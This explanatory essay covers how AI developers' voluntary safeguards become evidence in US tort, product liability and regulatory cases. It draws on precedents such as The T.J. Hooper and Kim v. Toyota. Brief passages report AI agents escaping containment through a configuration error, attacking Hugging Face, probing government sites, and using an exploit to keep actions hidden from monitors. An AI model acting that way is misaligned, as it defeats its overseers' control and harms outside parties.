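# When Voluntary AI Safeguards Become Evidence in Litigation and Regulation

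## What voluntary safeguards are and how they reach a court

Voluntary AI safeguards are safety measures that AI developers adopt even though no law requires them. Some are technical, such as a filter that blocks instructions for making a weapon. Others are tests, internal rules or public promises. When someone is harmed or a regulator opens an investigation, these measures and related paperwork can become evidence. The developer will offer a safeguard to show that it took care, while the injured person's lawyer may offer the same safeguard to show that the developer understood the danger.

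Most of the law discussed below is American. Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, comes mainly from the decisions of state judges, so the fifty states have related but different versions of it. Many of the same points apply in other common law countries such as Britain and Canada, as van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung note in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024).

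### The main kinds of safeguard

The simplest safeguards limit what a chatbot will do. In a refusal, the model declines a request. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, will withhold practical information about weapons from users under 18. The limit applies even if a teenager shows no sign of violent intent, according to Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. A filter is separate software that screens requests or answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs filters called classifiers and has a bounty programme for outsiders who find holes in them. Age checks sort users before refusals or filters apply. OpenAI automatically gives a version with stronger protections to anyone whom its system estimates to be under 18, or who gives an age between 13 and 17, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT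 for Teens* (August 2026).

Developers also test models before release for abilities such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic does some of this testing itself and has worked with outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic publishes results in a "system card" with each new family of models.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The evaluator METR, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), counted twelve companies that had published one. All twelve described protections for models in use, but only eight set conditions for halting development. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company undertakes not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends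 safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. (A plaintiff's lawyer would very much like to see a rejection.)

A behaviour specification describes how the model should behave, whereas a framework sets out what the company will do. Anthropic's specification is called Claude's Constitution, and OpenAI's, the Model Spec, includes provisions for users under 18.

Monitoring is meant to catch what the other measures miss. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated systems that watch the company's most capable models during training and evaluation. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after these systems detect worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

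Pausing training is the most costly kind of voluntary safeguard. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September 2026, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks to the first stage of training for the company's next model. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with safety progress by January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

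These measures protect different people. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sorts them by stage: containment during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after public release. A teenager using ChatGPT depends mostly on protection against misuse. The owner of a website that an escaped research agent breaks into depends on containment, and may never have dealt with the developer.

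Some safeguards that AI developers once adopted by choice are now a legal duty in California, where Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a safety framework. Anthropic and OpenAI have responded by keeping two sets of documents. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal obligations and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy, revised in February 2026, as a voluntary policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the California statute and the EU AI Act, and the company keeps its Preparedness Framework as a separate document.

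### Four legal routes

Negligence is the most general route to court. The injured person (the plaintiff) must prove that the developer owed a duty of care, that the developer fell below the standard of care (the caution a reasonable actor would use), that this failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. Conduct that injures nobody does not support a claim, however reckless it was. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the burden of proof as a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more than 50 per cent likely. A jury ordinarily decides what was reasonable.

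In product liability, the plaintiff must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may be in the design or the warnings, and again a jury usually decides. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the doctrine as a mixture of strict and negligence-like rules that differs considerably between states, despite its reputation for strictness. Under a strict rule, the maker pays even if it was careful. Courts must also first decide whether software is a "product" at all. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that courts most often said no, unless the software was part of a physical object. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims go forward against the chatbot company Character Technologies, so the older answer is no longer a reliable guide for chatbots.

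Consumer protection law governs what a firm tells its customers. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, must show that a firm made a material statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers. It does not have to prove that the firm meant to deceive or that anyone suffered physical harm. State attorneys general bring similar cases under state statutes, and many states also let consumers sue. State requirements on intent and loss vary. A judge may decide the case, or a jury in some state cases. The FTC's commissioners can also decide a case after an in-house hearing, and the firm can appeal their ruling to a federal court.

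To impose a regulatory penalty, the government must prove that the firm violated a specific legal duty, but it does not have to wait for an accident. In federal court, a jury may decide whether the violation occurred, and the judge then sets the amount. Some agencies can impose penalties themselves, subject to court review. The money goes to the government rather than to a victim, so a firm can face both a penalty and a damages claim over the same events.

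### From a draft rule to a jury's verdict

Suppose that in March a chatbot developer adopts an internal rule that a trained employee must read every conversation its software flags as showing a risk of self-harm. In September a user dies by suicide. The software had flagged several of the user's conversations, but no employee had read them. The user's family sues for negligence.

By then, the rule has a drafting history. A product manager wrote the first draft, perhaps with a one-hour deadline for review. A colleague estimated how many conversations the software would flag each day and how many reviewers the company would need. Somebody objected to the cost, and the final version left out the deadline. All of these drafts and comments are potential evidence, and they are often more revealing than the rule itself. Confidential exchanges with a lawyer to get legal advice are privileged, so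 the company can withhold them, but copying a lawyer into an ordinary business discussion does not make it privileged.

Once the developer can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records. If it destroys electronic files to keep them from the other side, a federal judge may tell the jury to presume that the files were unfavourable to the developer.

The family probably doesn't know about the rule when it files suit and learns of it in discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents and testimony. In federal court, material must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, but it need not be admissible at trial. The family's lawyers ask for every policy on self-harm, along with drafts and figures on how many flagged conversations staff read. The developer may object that the request is too broad or would expose trade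 secrets and other users' conversations. To protect that information, judges often order disclosure under confidentiality terms, with names removed. The lawyers can also question employees under oath to find out whether anyone followed the rule.

Developers' safety records are likely to grow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, ideally a "safety case", which is an evidence-based argument about risk. A developer that follows this advice will have a dated document explaining why it thought a risk acceptable. Whether the document helps or hurts the developer in court will depend on how good the reasoning was.

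After discovery, the court faces three questions that are easy to confuse. The judge decides whether the jury may hear the evidence and what it may be used to prove, and the jury decides how much weight to give it.

A jury may hear only admissible evidence, and evidence must be relevant to be admissible. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states have adopted with changes, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. The March rule easily meets this test, but the judge can still exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice or confusion substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

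The rule against hearsay is a further hurdle for internal documents, and they tend to clear it more easily when used against the company that wrote them than on its behalf. Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers to prove that the statement is true. An instruction such as "send these conversations to a reviewer" asserts nothing, so the rule does not apply to it. The rule can apply to a memo claiming that staff review 95 per cent of flagged conversations within an hour. If the family offers the memo against the developer, it comes in as an opponent's own statement. If the developer offers it in its own favour, the developer needs an exception, such as the one for routine business records, or a live witness.

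What the evidence may prove depends on why a party offers it. The March rule can support an inference that the developer knew some users were at risk and that human review was practicable. It does not normally set the standard of care, because the jury must still decide what a reasonable developer would have done. If the developer had adopted the rule in October, after the death, it would be a subsequent remedial measure, a safety improvement made after the injury at issue. Federal judges must exclude such measures as proof of negligence or a defect, but may admit them for another purpose, such as showing that review was feasible if the developer disputes it. The judge can then instruct jurors to consider the rule only on feasibility, though they may not always manage to do so.

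The jury decides how much weight to give the evidence. It may give little weight to a rule that assigned three employees 40,000 conversations a day to read, or it may conclude that the company still attempted more than other firms did. The family must also prove causation, so the jury has to decide whether review would have made any difference. Choi identifies this as one of the harder issues in AI cases because the developer can argue that additional safety measures could not have prevented the injury.

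Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the parties settle the great majority of viable tort claims before judgment. A damaging document can therefore raise the price of a settlement even if no judge has ruled on it. In an FTC hearing or a trial without a jury, the same person may decide all three questions, so the separation between them matters less.

### The same safeguard as shield and as accusation

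A firm can use a safeguard in its defence to support one claim, that it took care. Opponents can use the same safeguard to support several claims against the firm, and each needs different proof. The claim that the firm knew requires evidence that it recognised the danger. The claim that it could have done more requires evidence that a precaution was available and would have helped. The claim that it broke a promise requires a statement, usually public, that the firm did not live up to.

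ChatGPT for Teens could be used in all of these ways. ABC7 San Francisco's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI launched it while facing a string of lawsuits over the harm or deaths of young people. OpenAI can present it as a serious effort to protect minors. A plaintiff can reply that a company does not build a separate version for teenagers unless it thinks the ordinary one carries particular risks for them, and that a firm able to estimate users' ages in August could perhaps have done so earlier. If a teenager came to harm before the launch, the limits on subsequent measures would apply. Outsiders can also test the advertised protections. The child safety group Common Sense Media tested the product and called it an unacceptable risk, with failures in five key areas, according to Bonifacic's *Child safety group calls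 ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (2026). A lawyer could use findings like these to argue "you promised", though OpenAI could contest the group's methods and a plaintiff would still have to connect a particular failure to a particular injury.

Monitoring figures work in a similar way. Rijo reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, which is evidence that somebody at the company acts on what its systems detect. OpenAI gave no baseline, so the number cannot show what share of dangerous conversations it caught. In a case where OpenAI made no referral, the others would establish that it had a way of making one. OpenAI has also said that monitoring models in training and testing takes roughly 20 per cent of the computing power used to run them, which could help it argue that wider coverage was a heavy burden. But it has acknowledged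 that its earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which models used tools, which helps an opponent argue that there was a gap and that the company was able to close it.

Even a pause in training can either help or hurt a developer as evidence. When OpenAI halted training in September, it said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). An opponent can later test that condition against the record. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found an exploit that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but Reuters noted that the two groups had not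 verified the fixes.

By Amodei's account, no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, which makes it look like more care than the situation demanded. But in the passage of his essay reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he also concedes that the company's alignment and security at the time of the decision fell short of what it now wanted for its next models. A plaintiff injured by an earlier model might read that passage to a jury as an admission that the old standard was too low. Anthropic would answer that its next model will be more capable and needs more protection, and that raising a standard does not make the previous one unreasonable.

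## Negligence: what industry practice and a firm's own rules prove

Whether an earlier safety standard was too low depends on what reasonable care required at the time. Both sides usually begin with industry custom, meaning what firms in a trade normally do. A developer that took the same precautions as its competitors will want to show that to the jury. But custom is only evidence of reasonable care. The classic American case on this point concerns two tugboats.

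### The tugs without radios

*The T. J. Hooper* (1932), written by Judge Learned Hand for the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, concerned two coal barges lost in a gale in March 1928. The tugs *Montrose* and *T. J. Hooper* were each towing three barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. At about midnight on 8 March, in fair weather, they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. They were in a gale before noon the next day, and each tug lost its last barge and the coal aboard, though the crews survived. The trial judge blamed the barges for being unfit for the voyage and the tugs for carrying no radio receivers, which meant they missed storm warnings that should have sent them into shelter.

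In *The T.J. Hooper*, a case summary for law students, Petersen notes that four other tugs in the area had radios, heard the warnings and anchored safely. According to H2O's casebook entry, also titled *The T.J. Hooper*, the plaintiffs also had evidence that the two captains would have turned back if they had heard the forecast. With causation established, the remaining objection was that tugs did not customarily carry radios, and some earlier decisions had treated custom as decisive.

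Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. In a passage quoted in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026), he accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts decide what the law requires. Some precautions are so important that a firm has no excuse for omitting them, even if all its competitors omit them too.

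A trade can be slow to adopt precautions for ordinary reasons. The tug owner pays for the radio, while the coal's owner bears much of the loss in a storm, and a tug owner who skips the expense can charge less for a tow. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly worry that one AI developer's careless practices will weaken its rivals' incentives to be careful.

Custom therefore tends to hurt a firm that falls below it more than it helps a firm that meets it. Van der Merwe and colleagues write that courts generally treat a failure to follow industry safety standards and best practices as strong evidence of negligence. A firm that did follow them has a respectable argument, but the plaintiff can cite the tugboat case in response. A developer whose framework sets no conditions for halting development could point out that four of the twelve companies in METR's comparison set none, but a jury could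 still find that all of them should have had some.

Hurwitz and Lu give a further reason for caution about custom in AI. Custom deserves respect largely because it reflects what a trade has learned over time, often from accidents, and AI developers have had little time to learn. In medicine, the profession's own practice largely defines the standard of care. Hurwitz and Lu doubt that AI engineers will receive similar deference, because AI engineering is not a licensed profession that disciplines its members.

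Customs can also form quickly under legal pressure. Röntgen demonstrated medical X-rays in 1895, and by 1897 American courts were admitting X-ray photographs as evidence. Surgeons were soon advised to use X-rays in difficult cases, even if mainly to protect themselves, and that motive presumably left patients no worse off. Refusal filters could likewise spread because firms want to protect themselves.

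### Putting numbers on a precaution

If custom does not decide what is reasonable, a court needs some other way to judge. Hand suggested one in 1947, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while its attendant was away. He compared the burden of a precaution (B) with the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the resulting loss (L). A firm is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

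B < P × L.

Suppose a developer is considering a filter that blocks requests for help with malicious code. The filter would cost $2 million a year, counting both computing power and the legitimate customers who leave because it blocks them by mistake. It would cut the annual chance that somebody uses the model to cause $100 million of damage from 4 per cent to 1 per cent. Only the reduction of 3 percentage points counts as P, so P × L is 0.03 × $100 million, or $3 million. Because that exceeds the filter's $2 million cost, a reasonable developer would install it.

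Suppose a second filter would cost the developer another $1.5 million a year and cut the remaining chance of harm from 1 per cent to half a per cent. It would prevent only $500,000 of expected damage a year, so under the formula, a developer that installs it does more than negligence law requires.

Nobody knows P with much confidence. If P were really 2 per cent without the first filter and half a per cent with it, the filter's benefit would be $1.5 million and the developer could reasonably do without it. A developer's test results may be the best available evidence of P, and its budget discussions the best evidence of B, which is one reason plaintiffs want both in discovery.

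Jurors seldom see this formula. Courts more often list the same considerations in words: the likelihood of injury, its seriousness and the burden of avoiding it. A dissenting judge did so in the New York Court of Appeals' *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera* (2005).

### A firm's own rules

A company's internal rules raise a different problem from custom, because the defendant chose the precaution itself. Suppose a developer's published safety framework requires an outside team to spend four weeks testing each new model's hacking ability before release. No statute requires the test. The developer is behind schedule and releases a model without it. A criminal uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient suffers a lasting injury because treatment comes too late. The patient sues the developer for negligence.

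Most American courts would let the jury hear about the framework and the missing test, and would tell jurors that neither decides the case. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Saunders v. Consumers Energy*, a 2022 decision in which a federal court in Michigan treated a utility's internal standards as relevant to whether it had been careful, but not as binding. The patient would still have to persuade the jury that a reasonable developer would have run the test. The developer could explain that it had tested a nearly identical model a month earlier and found nothing alarming. If the developer had run the test, it could have offered the framework as evidence of its care under the same approach.

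New York is more protective of firms. In *Sherman v. Robinson* (1992), a teenager used a driving licence he had found to buy alcohol from a convenience store. Another teenager in his group later crashed with a raised blood-alcohol level and severely injured a passenger. One of the passenger's arguments was that the store's company manual created a separate duty of care. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, rejected this in a footnote. It said that breaking an internal rule is not negligence in itself, and that if the rule demands more than reasonable care, breaking it is not even evidence of negligence.

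The same court applied the limit in *Gilson*. The Metropolitan Opera's staff guidelines told ushers to escort ticket holders with flashlights in low light. By Estelle Gilson's account, a man with Parkinson's disease returned late from the interval without an escort, lost his balance and knocked her down four steps. The court held that the guidelines went beyond ordinary care and could not support liability. It ruled the same way in 2016 in a case against a youth hockey association that had not enforced its zero-tolerance policy on abusive spectators, as the New York Appellate Digest reports. In *Sebhat v MTA New York City Transit*, an appeal court reversed a plaintiff's verdict of about $1.5 million and ordered a new trial on liability, partly because the trial judge had admitted internal rules that set a higher standard than ordinary care.

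Someone has to know what reasonable care requires before deciding whether a rule exceeds it, and that is the question the trial is supposed to answer. In *Danbois v. New York Central*, a railway case, the trial judge left the decision to the jury and told them to ignore the rule if it set a higher standard than reasonable prudence. In *Lesser v. Manhattan and Bronx Surface Transit Operating Authority*, where the rule told bus drivers to make every effort to clear snow from the steps, the court held that a judge must exclude from evidence a rule that exceeds reasonable care.

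In New York, our developer would therefore argue that four weeks of outside testing is more than reasonable care demands, and would probably call a witness to testify that its competitors do less. If the judge agreed, the patient could not use the broken rule as evidence of negligence, but other evidence might still be admitted. In *Slaughter v City of New York*, somebody fell from a top bunk that had no guardrail. The court would not treat breach of a stricter internal policy as evidence of negligence, but a maintenance director had testified that staff knew unguarded bunks were dangerous, and that testimony was enough to raise a question about what the operator knew. An email from a safety researcher warning against an untested release could help the patient in the same way. In *Gilson v Metropolitan Opera*, the lower court, New York's Appellate Division, also left open the possibility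 of a different result for a plaintiff who had relied on the rule to her detriment.

Virginia goes furthest in excluding a company's private rules. In *Virginia Railway & Power Co. v. Godsey* (1915), the court held that a company cannot set the legal standard of its duty to others by adopting private rules, which may require more or less than the law does. The plaintiff could not use the railway's rules against it, nor could the railway have used them to prove that it was careful. The idea already existed. *Taddeo v. Tilton* (1936), from the New York Appellate Division, quotes an older decision that says much the same and contrasts private rules with statutes, which do fix a duty towards the people they protect. The Supreme Court of Virginia reaffirmed the exclusion in a traffic case, *Pullen v. Nickens* (1983). Federal courts have followed it too. In *Hottle v. Beech Aircraft Corp* (1995),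 the Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of an aircraft maker's internal documents in a suit that a widow had brought over her husband's death and lost at trial. In Virginia, then, the patient's jury might never learn that the developer's own rules required a test.

### Does admitting the rules punish careful firms?

According to KPM Law's *Your Company's Policies, Procedures and Safety Rules*, the Virginia court made the practical argument that the law should encourage companies to adopt safety rules, and that companies would stop if plaintiffs could use the rules against them. KPM Law, which advises defendants, says the court also compared private rules to repairs made after an accident, which judges generally exclude as evidence too. In 1898, the Minnesota Supreme Court had called stricter company rules "meritorious" because they make employees more careful.

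This argument has some merit. If two developers each release an untested model, but only one has a framework that requires testing, only that developer has broken a rule of its own that a lawyer can show the jury.

The exclusion also fits how negligence law treats a defendant's opinions. In *Vaughan v. Menlove*, an 1837 English case that Hurwitz and Lu discuss, neighbours repeatedly warned a man that his hayrick might catch fire. He thought it was safe, but it burned, and the court held him to the standard of a prudent person regardless of his belief. If sincerely believing that something is safe is no defence, it seems odd to treat a defendant's belief in extra precautions as proof of fault.

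Plaintiffs can answer with *Stevens v. Boston Elevated Railway*, decided by the highest court in Massachusetts in 1904. The court reasoned that the methods a business adopts to protect others are "some evidence of what he thinks necessary or proper" for their safety. A developer that put a four-week test into its release schedule, and ran it for its last three models, will also struggle to argue that the test was impracticable or ruinously expensive. Its past use of the test bears directly on the burden of precautions, B in Hand's formula, and the jury can consider it without treating the company's opinion as the law.

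The comparison with later repairs is also weak. A repair may reflect something the firm learned only from the accident, whereas a rule already in force shows what the firm had in mind beforehand. Excluding evidence of later repairs protects a firm that has just made something safer, but excluding evidence of a rule the firm broke protects a firm that failed to do what it had decided was safer. Under *Godsey*, a firm that followed its rules gets no credit for doing so.

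Admitting a firm's rules as evidence is more likely to make the rules vaguer than to stop firms from writing them. Massachusetts firms kept writing rules after 1904, and AI developers have published frameworks even though most states would admit them. Companies have other reasons to write rules, such as preventing accidents. A lawyer who expects a framework to be used in court will prefer "testing as appropriate" to "four weeks of testing by an outside team", and staff will find the vaguer version harder to follow. This is a drawback of the majority approach, but it doesn't justify keeping the rules from the jury altogether.

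### The missing alarm

The hardest cases are those in which a firm has one rule on paper and another in practice. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth vs. Angelo Todesca Corporation* (2006) is one of them. Todesca was a trucking and paving company. Its safety manual said that all vehicles were to have reversing alarms, although no state or federal law required one on the truck in question. In about November 2000 a driver, Brian Gauthier, noticed that the alarm on his truck was missing. The company's mechanics had none in stock. Gauthier kept driving, and each day he wrote on his inspection report that the alarm was missing. (A driver whose truck was off the road did not get paid.)

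On 1 December Gauthier was delivering asphalt to a road-widening site where a police officer was directing traffic. He told the officer that he would be backing up next, but nobody told the officer that the truck had no alarm. Gauthier turned off his radios, opened his window, checked his mirrors and reversed at walking pace. The officer walked into the truck's blind spot. Other drivers sounded their horns, but the truck ran over his legs, and he died later that day.

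This was a criminal prosecution, but the Massachusetts offence of motor vehicle homicide requires only ordinary negligence, which the state must prove beyond reasonable doubt. The jury convicted the company, and the judge fined it $2,500. An intermediate appeal court overturned the conviction, but the Supreme Judicial Court restored it by four votes to three, holding that an employee's breach of a safety rule meant to protect other people is evidence of negligence. The majority also relied on custom, since the officer might have expected to hear an alarm. It decided only that a rational jury could have convicted on the evidence, not that reversing without an alarm is always negligent.

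The dissenting judges pointed to how the company behaved in practice. Alarms often broke, and nobody at the company had heard of taking a truck off the road because its alarm was broken. The dissenters thought the company's real policy was to keep driving and replace the alarm as soon as practicable. In their view, that might show that the company thought a truck was safer with an alarm, but not that it thought a truck without one was unsafe. The majority replied that this was a point for closing argument.

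An AI developer could try the dissenters' argument. If its records showed that it had released three earlier models with the testing unfinished, and that managers routinely approved this, it could say that its real rule was to test when time allowed. That defence would be awkward for a company that has published the framework. The dissent may also support it less than the developer hopes. The dissenters were asking whether Gauthier drove carelessly, and they expressly treated the company's own fault in not replacing the alarm as a separate question. In the hospital case, the company's own decision to skip the test would be at issue.

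The courts also disagreed about causation. The intermediate court thought it speculative that an alarm would have saved an officer who had ignored much louder horns. The Supreme Judicial Court thought a jury could find that a distinctive beep close to his ear would have alerted him even though the horns had not. The patient's case requires more inferences. The test would have to have revealed the model's hacking ability, the developer would then have to have delayed the release or added protections, and the delay or protections would have to have stopped this particular criminal.

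### A survey of 107 cases

Hurwitz and Lu cite *Todesca* for the point that internal policies can be evidence for or against a company, and they examine how courts handle such evidence more generally. They searched Westlaw, a legal database, for phrases such as "industry standard" close to "liability", together with terms for negligence, defective design and the main engineering bodies. They read the results and kept 107 cases with a relevant discussion. They use "standard" broadly to cover government regulations, the published standards of engineering bodies, trade customs and companies' own policies.

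Parties most often used a standard as a benchmark to argue over whether a defendant had been careful or a product was defective. They also used standards to show what a firm should have known at the time, that a precaution was feasible, that the injured person was to blame, or that a claim of compliance was false. Some defendants used them to resist punitive damages. A few plaintiffs argued that a standard itself created a duty, but courts were wary of this argument unless the law had adopted the standard.

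Hurwitz and Lu found that compliance with a standard was "almost never conclusive" and that non-compliance was rarely enough by itself. The exceptions came mainly from statutes that attach a presumption to compliance and from federal rules that displace state claims. They were most surprised by how often the dispute was about whether the jury should hear of the standard at all. In one Mississippi case, an electrical engineering standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what the industry widely knew in 1974. In another case, a training regulation addressed to employers was poor evidence that a forklift operator had been careless.

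Both problems will come up with AI. If a rival publishes a better testing protocol a month after our developer's release, the patient cannot assume that the protocol was already common knowledge at the time of the release. Guidance written for hospitals that use AI may do little to establish what the company that trained the model should have done.

Hurwitz and Lu say their sample is too small for econometric analysis, and they offer the survey as a set of recurring questions rather than firm conclusions. It contains only reported decisions, whereas most tort claims settle, so "almost never" describes what judges wrote, not how often firms paid. Hurwitz and Lu also gave ChatGPT their outlines and case summaries, asked it to look for further patterns, and had it draft the survey and the discussion of AI, which they then revised. They asked it along the way whether it was making anything up,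 but one footnote in the published article still merges a Pennsylvania case and a New York case into a single Michigan one, so a lawyer should check the citations before using them. The main finding is more reliable than the details because it agrees with what courts have said since the T.J. Hooper tugboat case.

### When a safeguard becomes a duty

In all these cases, the safeguard is evidence about a duty the firm already owed. A plaintiff can also make the bolder claim that, by adopting the safeguard, the firm took on a new duty to carry it out properly. That claim matters most where the ordinary duty is in doubt. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that some courts may refuse to hold AI developers responsible for what criminals do with their models, just as some have shielded gun makers. The patient in the hospital case would then need another source of duty.

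When a voluntary safeguard creates a duty of care, it usually does so under the doctrine of voluntary undertaking. The most cited version is in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law that is not itself law but that judges often follow. Under section 323, anyone who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's property must perform it with reasonable care. Section 324A extends the duty to third parties whom the service should protect. Both sections cover only physical harm, and neither makes a promise enforceable on its own. Under either section, a plaintiff can win by showing that careless performance increased the risk of harm, or that someone's reliance on the undertaking led to the harm. Under section 324A, a plaintiff can also win by showing that the defendant had taken over a duty that someone else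 owed to the victim, which might apply to an outside firm that agreed to do a developer's safety testing.

Increased risk is hard to show because many courts compare the situation with what it would have been if the defendant had never undertaken the task. On that comparison, skipping the test did not make the model more dangerous than it would have been if the framework had never mentioned testing. The answer might change if the developer had removed a filter because it expected the test to make the filter unnecessary.

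The remaining ground is reliance. The patient had probably never heard of the framework, but the hospital's head of security might have read it and cancelled her own assessment of the model because an outside team was going to do one. In that case, section 324A would let the patient build a claim on the hospital's reliance if the developer had undertaken the testing for the hospital's benefit. The developer would deny that it had undertaken anything for this hospital in particular. A promise to a particular person, such as a platform's assurance to a user that it will remove a post, is much easier to rely on than a policy addressed to the public.

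The theory failed in the *Syngenta* corn litigation. Syngenta had sold genetically modified corn seed in the United States before China approved the corn for import. China turned away American shipments, and farmers sued over the fall in the price of their crops. They argued, among other things, that Syngenta had voluntarily undertaken to comply with an industry policy. A federal court in Kansas rejected that argument in 2017, in a case where the farmers claimed only economic loss. Their ordinary negligence claim survived, and a jury found for Kansas farmers that June. Hurwitz and Lu conclude from the case that courts typically look for reliance or increased risk, and that an aspirational programme is not enough.

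In the hospital case, the patient would therefore have a better chance than the hospital. The hospital's lost income while its computers were down is economic loss, like the farmers', and a claim for it based on the framework would probably fail. The patient has a physical injury, so that claim could at least reach the argument about reliance, where the framework's wording would matter a good deal. If the framework let the company's leadership waive any test, the developer could say that no sensible head of security would have relied on it to cancel her own assessment.

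## Product liability: safeguards as proof that a safer design was possible

The jury judges the developer's conduct in a negligence case but the product itself in a design defect case, so a plaintiff claiming a design defect need not show that the developer broke its own rules or did less than its competitors. It helps the plaintiff most to show that the developer could have used a safer design, and the plaintiff's lawyer will look for one first among the developer's other products.

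All of this assumes that the court treats the AI system as a product, which is still unsettled. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, says product liability also has limited scope for internal deployment and open-source release. If a research agent deployed internally escapes and breaks into a website, the website's owner would therefore probably have to sue in negligence.

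### Two tests for a defective design

Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh the burden of making it safer. This is close to Hand's formula, applied to the product instead of the firm. California's *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978) gave juries a list of factors that Pennsylvania later borrowed: how serious and likely the danger is, whether a safer alternative was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had for the product and its users.

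States differ on who bears the burden of proof in design-defect cases. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a design is defective if the maker left out a reasonable alternative, so plaintiffs in states that follow it normally have to identify one. In California, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. California reserves this test for products that people can judge from everyday experience. Many states let a plaintiff argue under either test or both.

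Under the risk-utility test, a safeguard is evidence of a safer design's feasibility, cost and side effects. Under the consumer expectations test, it matters mostly through publicity. A parent who has read about special protections for teenagers will expect a safer chatbot than a parent who hasn't, and a jury may find that expectation reasonable. But a plaintiff can hardly argue that ordinary consumers expected a safeguard nobody had heard of, so the risk-utility test is usually the better choice for a plaintiff relying on an obscure technical measure.

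### Borrowing from the firm's other products

*Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp* (2018), a California Supreme Court decision, shows how the borrowing works. In 2010, William Kim was driving a 2005 Toyota Tundra pickup down a mountain road in the rain when, by his account, an oncoming vehicle crossed into his lane. He swerved, lost control and went off the road, and the crash left him quadriplegic. He argued that the truck was defective because electronic stability control was not standard equipment. The system brakes individual wheels when a vehicle turns more or less sharply than the driver is steering.

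Toyota already knew how to fit stability control. It had made the system standard on some sport-utility vehicles in 2001 and 2004, and it sold the system as an option on the Tundra. One of its engineers had recommended making it standard on the 2005 truck. Kim's expert put the extra cost at $300 to $350 per vehicle. Toyota's product planning manager testified that pickup buyers cared about price and were not interested in the system. Kim's lawyers told the jury that Toyota knew pickups and sport-utility vehicles had similar risks, and had left the system out because it saw no competitive advantage.

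The jury found for Toyota anyway. Toyota's experts had testified that Kim was driving too fast, that stability control helps a vehicle go where the driver steers it, and that Kim was steering towards the embankment. Evidence that a maker could have added a safeguard doesn't prove that the safeguard would have prevented the accident.

An AI developer usually has several versions of one model in use, and a plaintiff can compare their safeguards. Suppose a developer's version for teenagers stops discussing methods of self-harm and connects the user to a crisis line, but its adult version does neither. A 19-year-old dies after a long conversation with the adult version. The family can argue that the developer had already built the safer design and knew what it cost to run. A plaintiff can also compare how the same model handles different risks. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, a teenager's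 parents contrast how ChatGPT handled suicide with its refusals of requests for copyrighted text.

The developer's best argument rests on the last *Barker* factor, the drawbacks of the alternative design. Nurses and novelists have good reasons to ask about self-harm, and a limit that suits 14-year-olds may make the product much worse for these adults. The argument is weaker against the crisis line than against the refusal, because showing an adult a telephone number takes almost nothing away from the product.

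A safeguard the firm sells as an option or ships switched off is harder to defend. Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026), in *USA Trends and Developments*, imagine such a case from the defence lawyer's side. A consumer AI application has filters, rate limits and prompts to seek help, but the company disables them by default because engagement falls when users can see them. After a vulnerable user is seriously harmed, the plaintiffs tell the jury, "They didn't have to design it this way," and show them the company's own test results.

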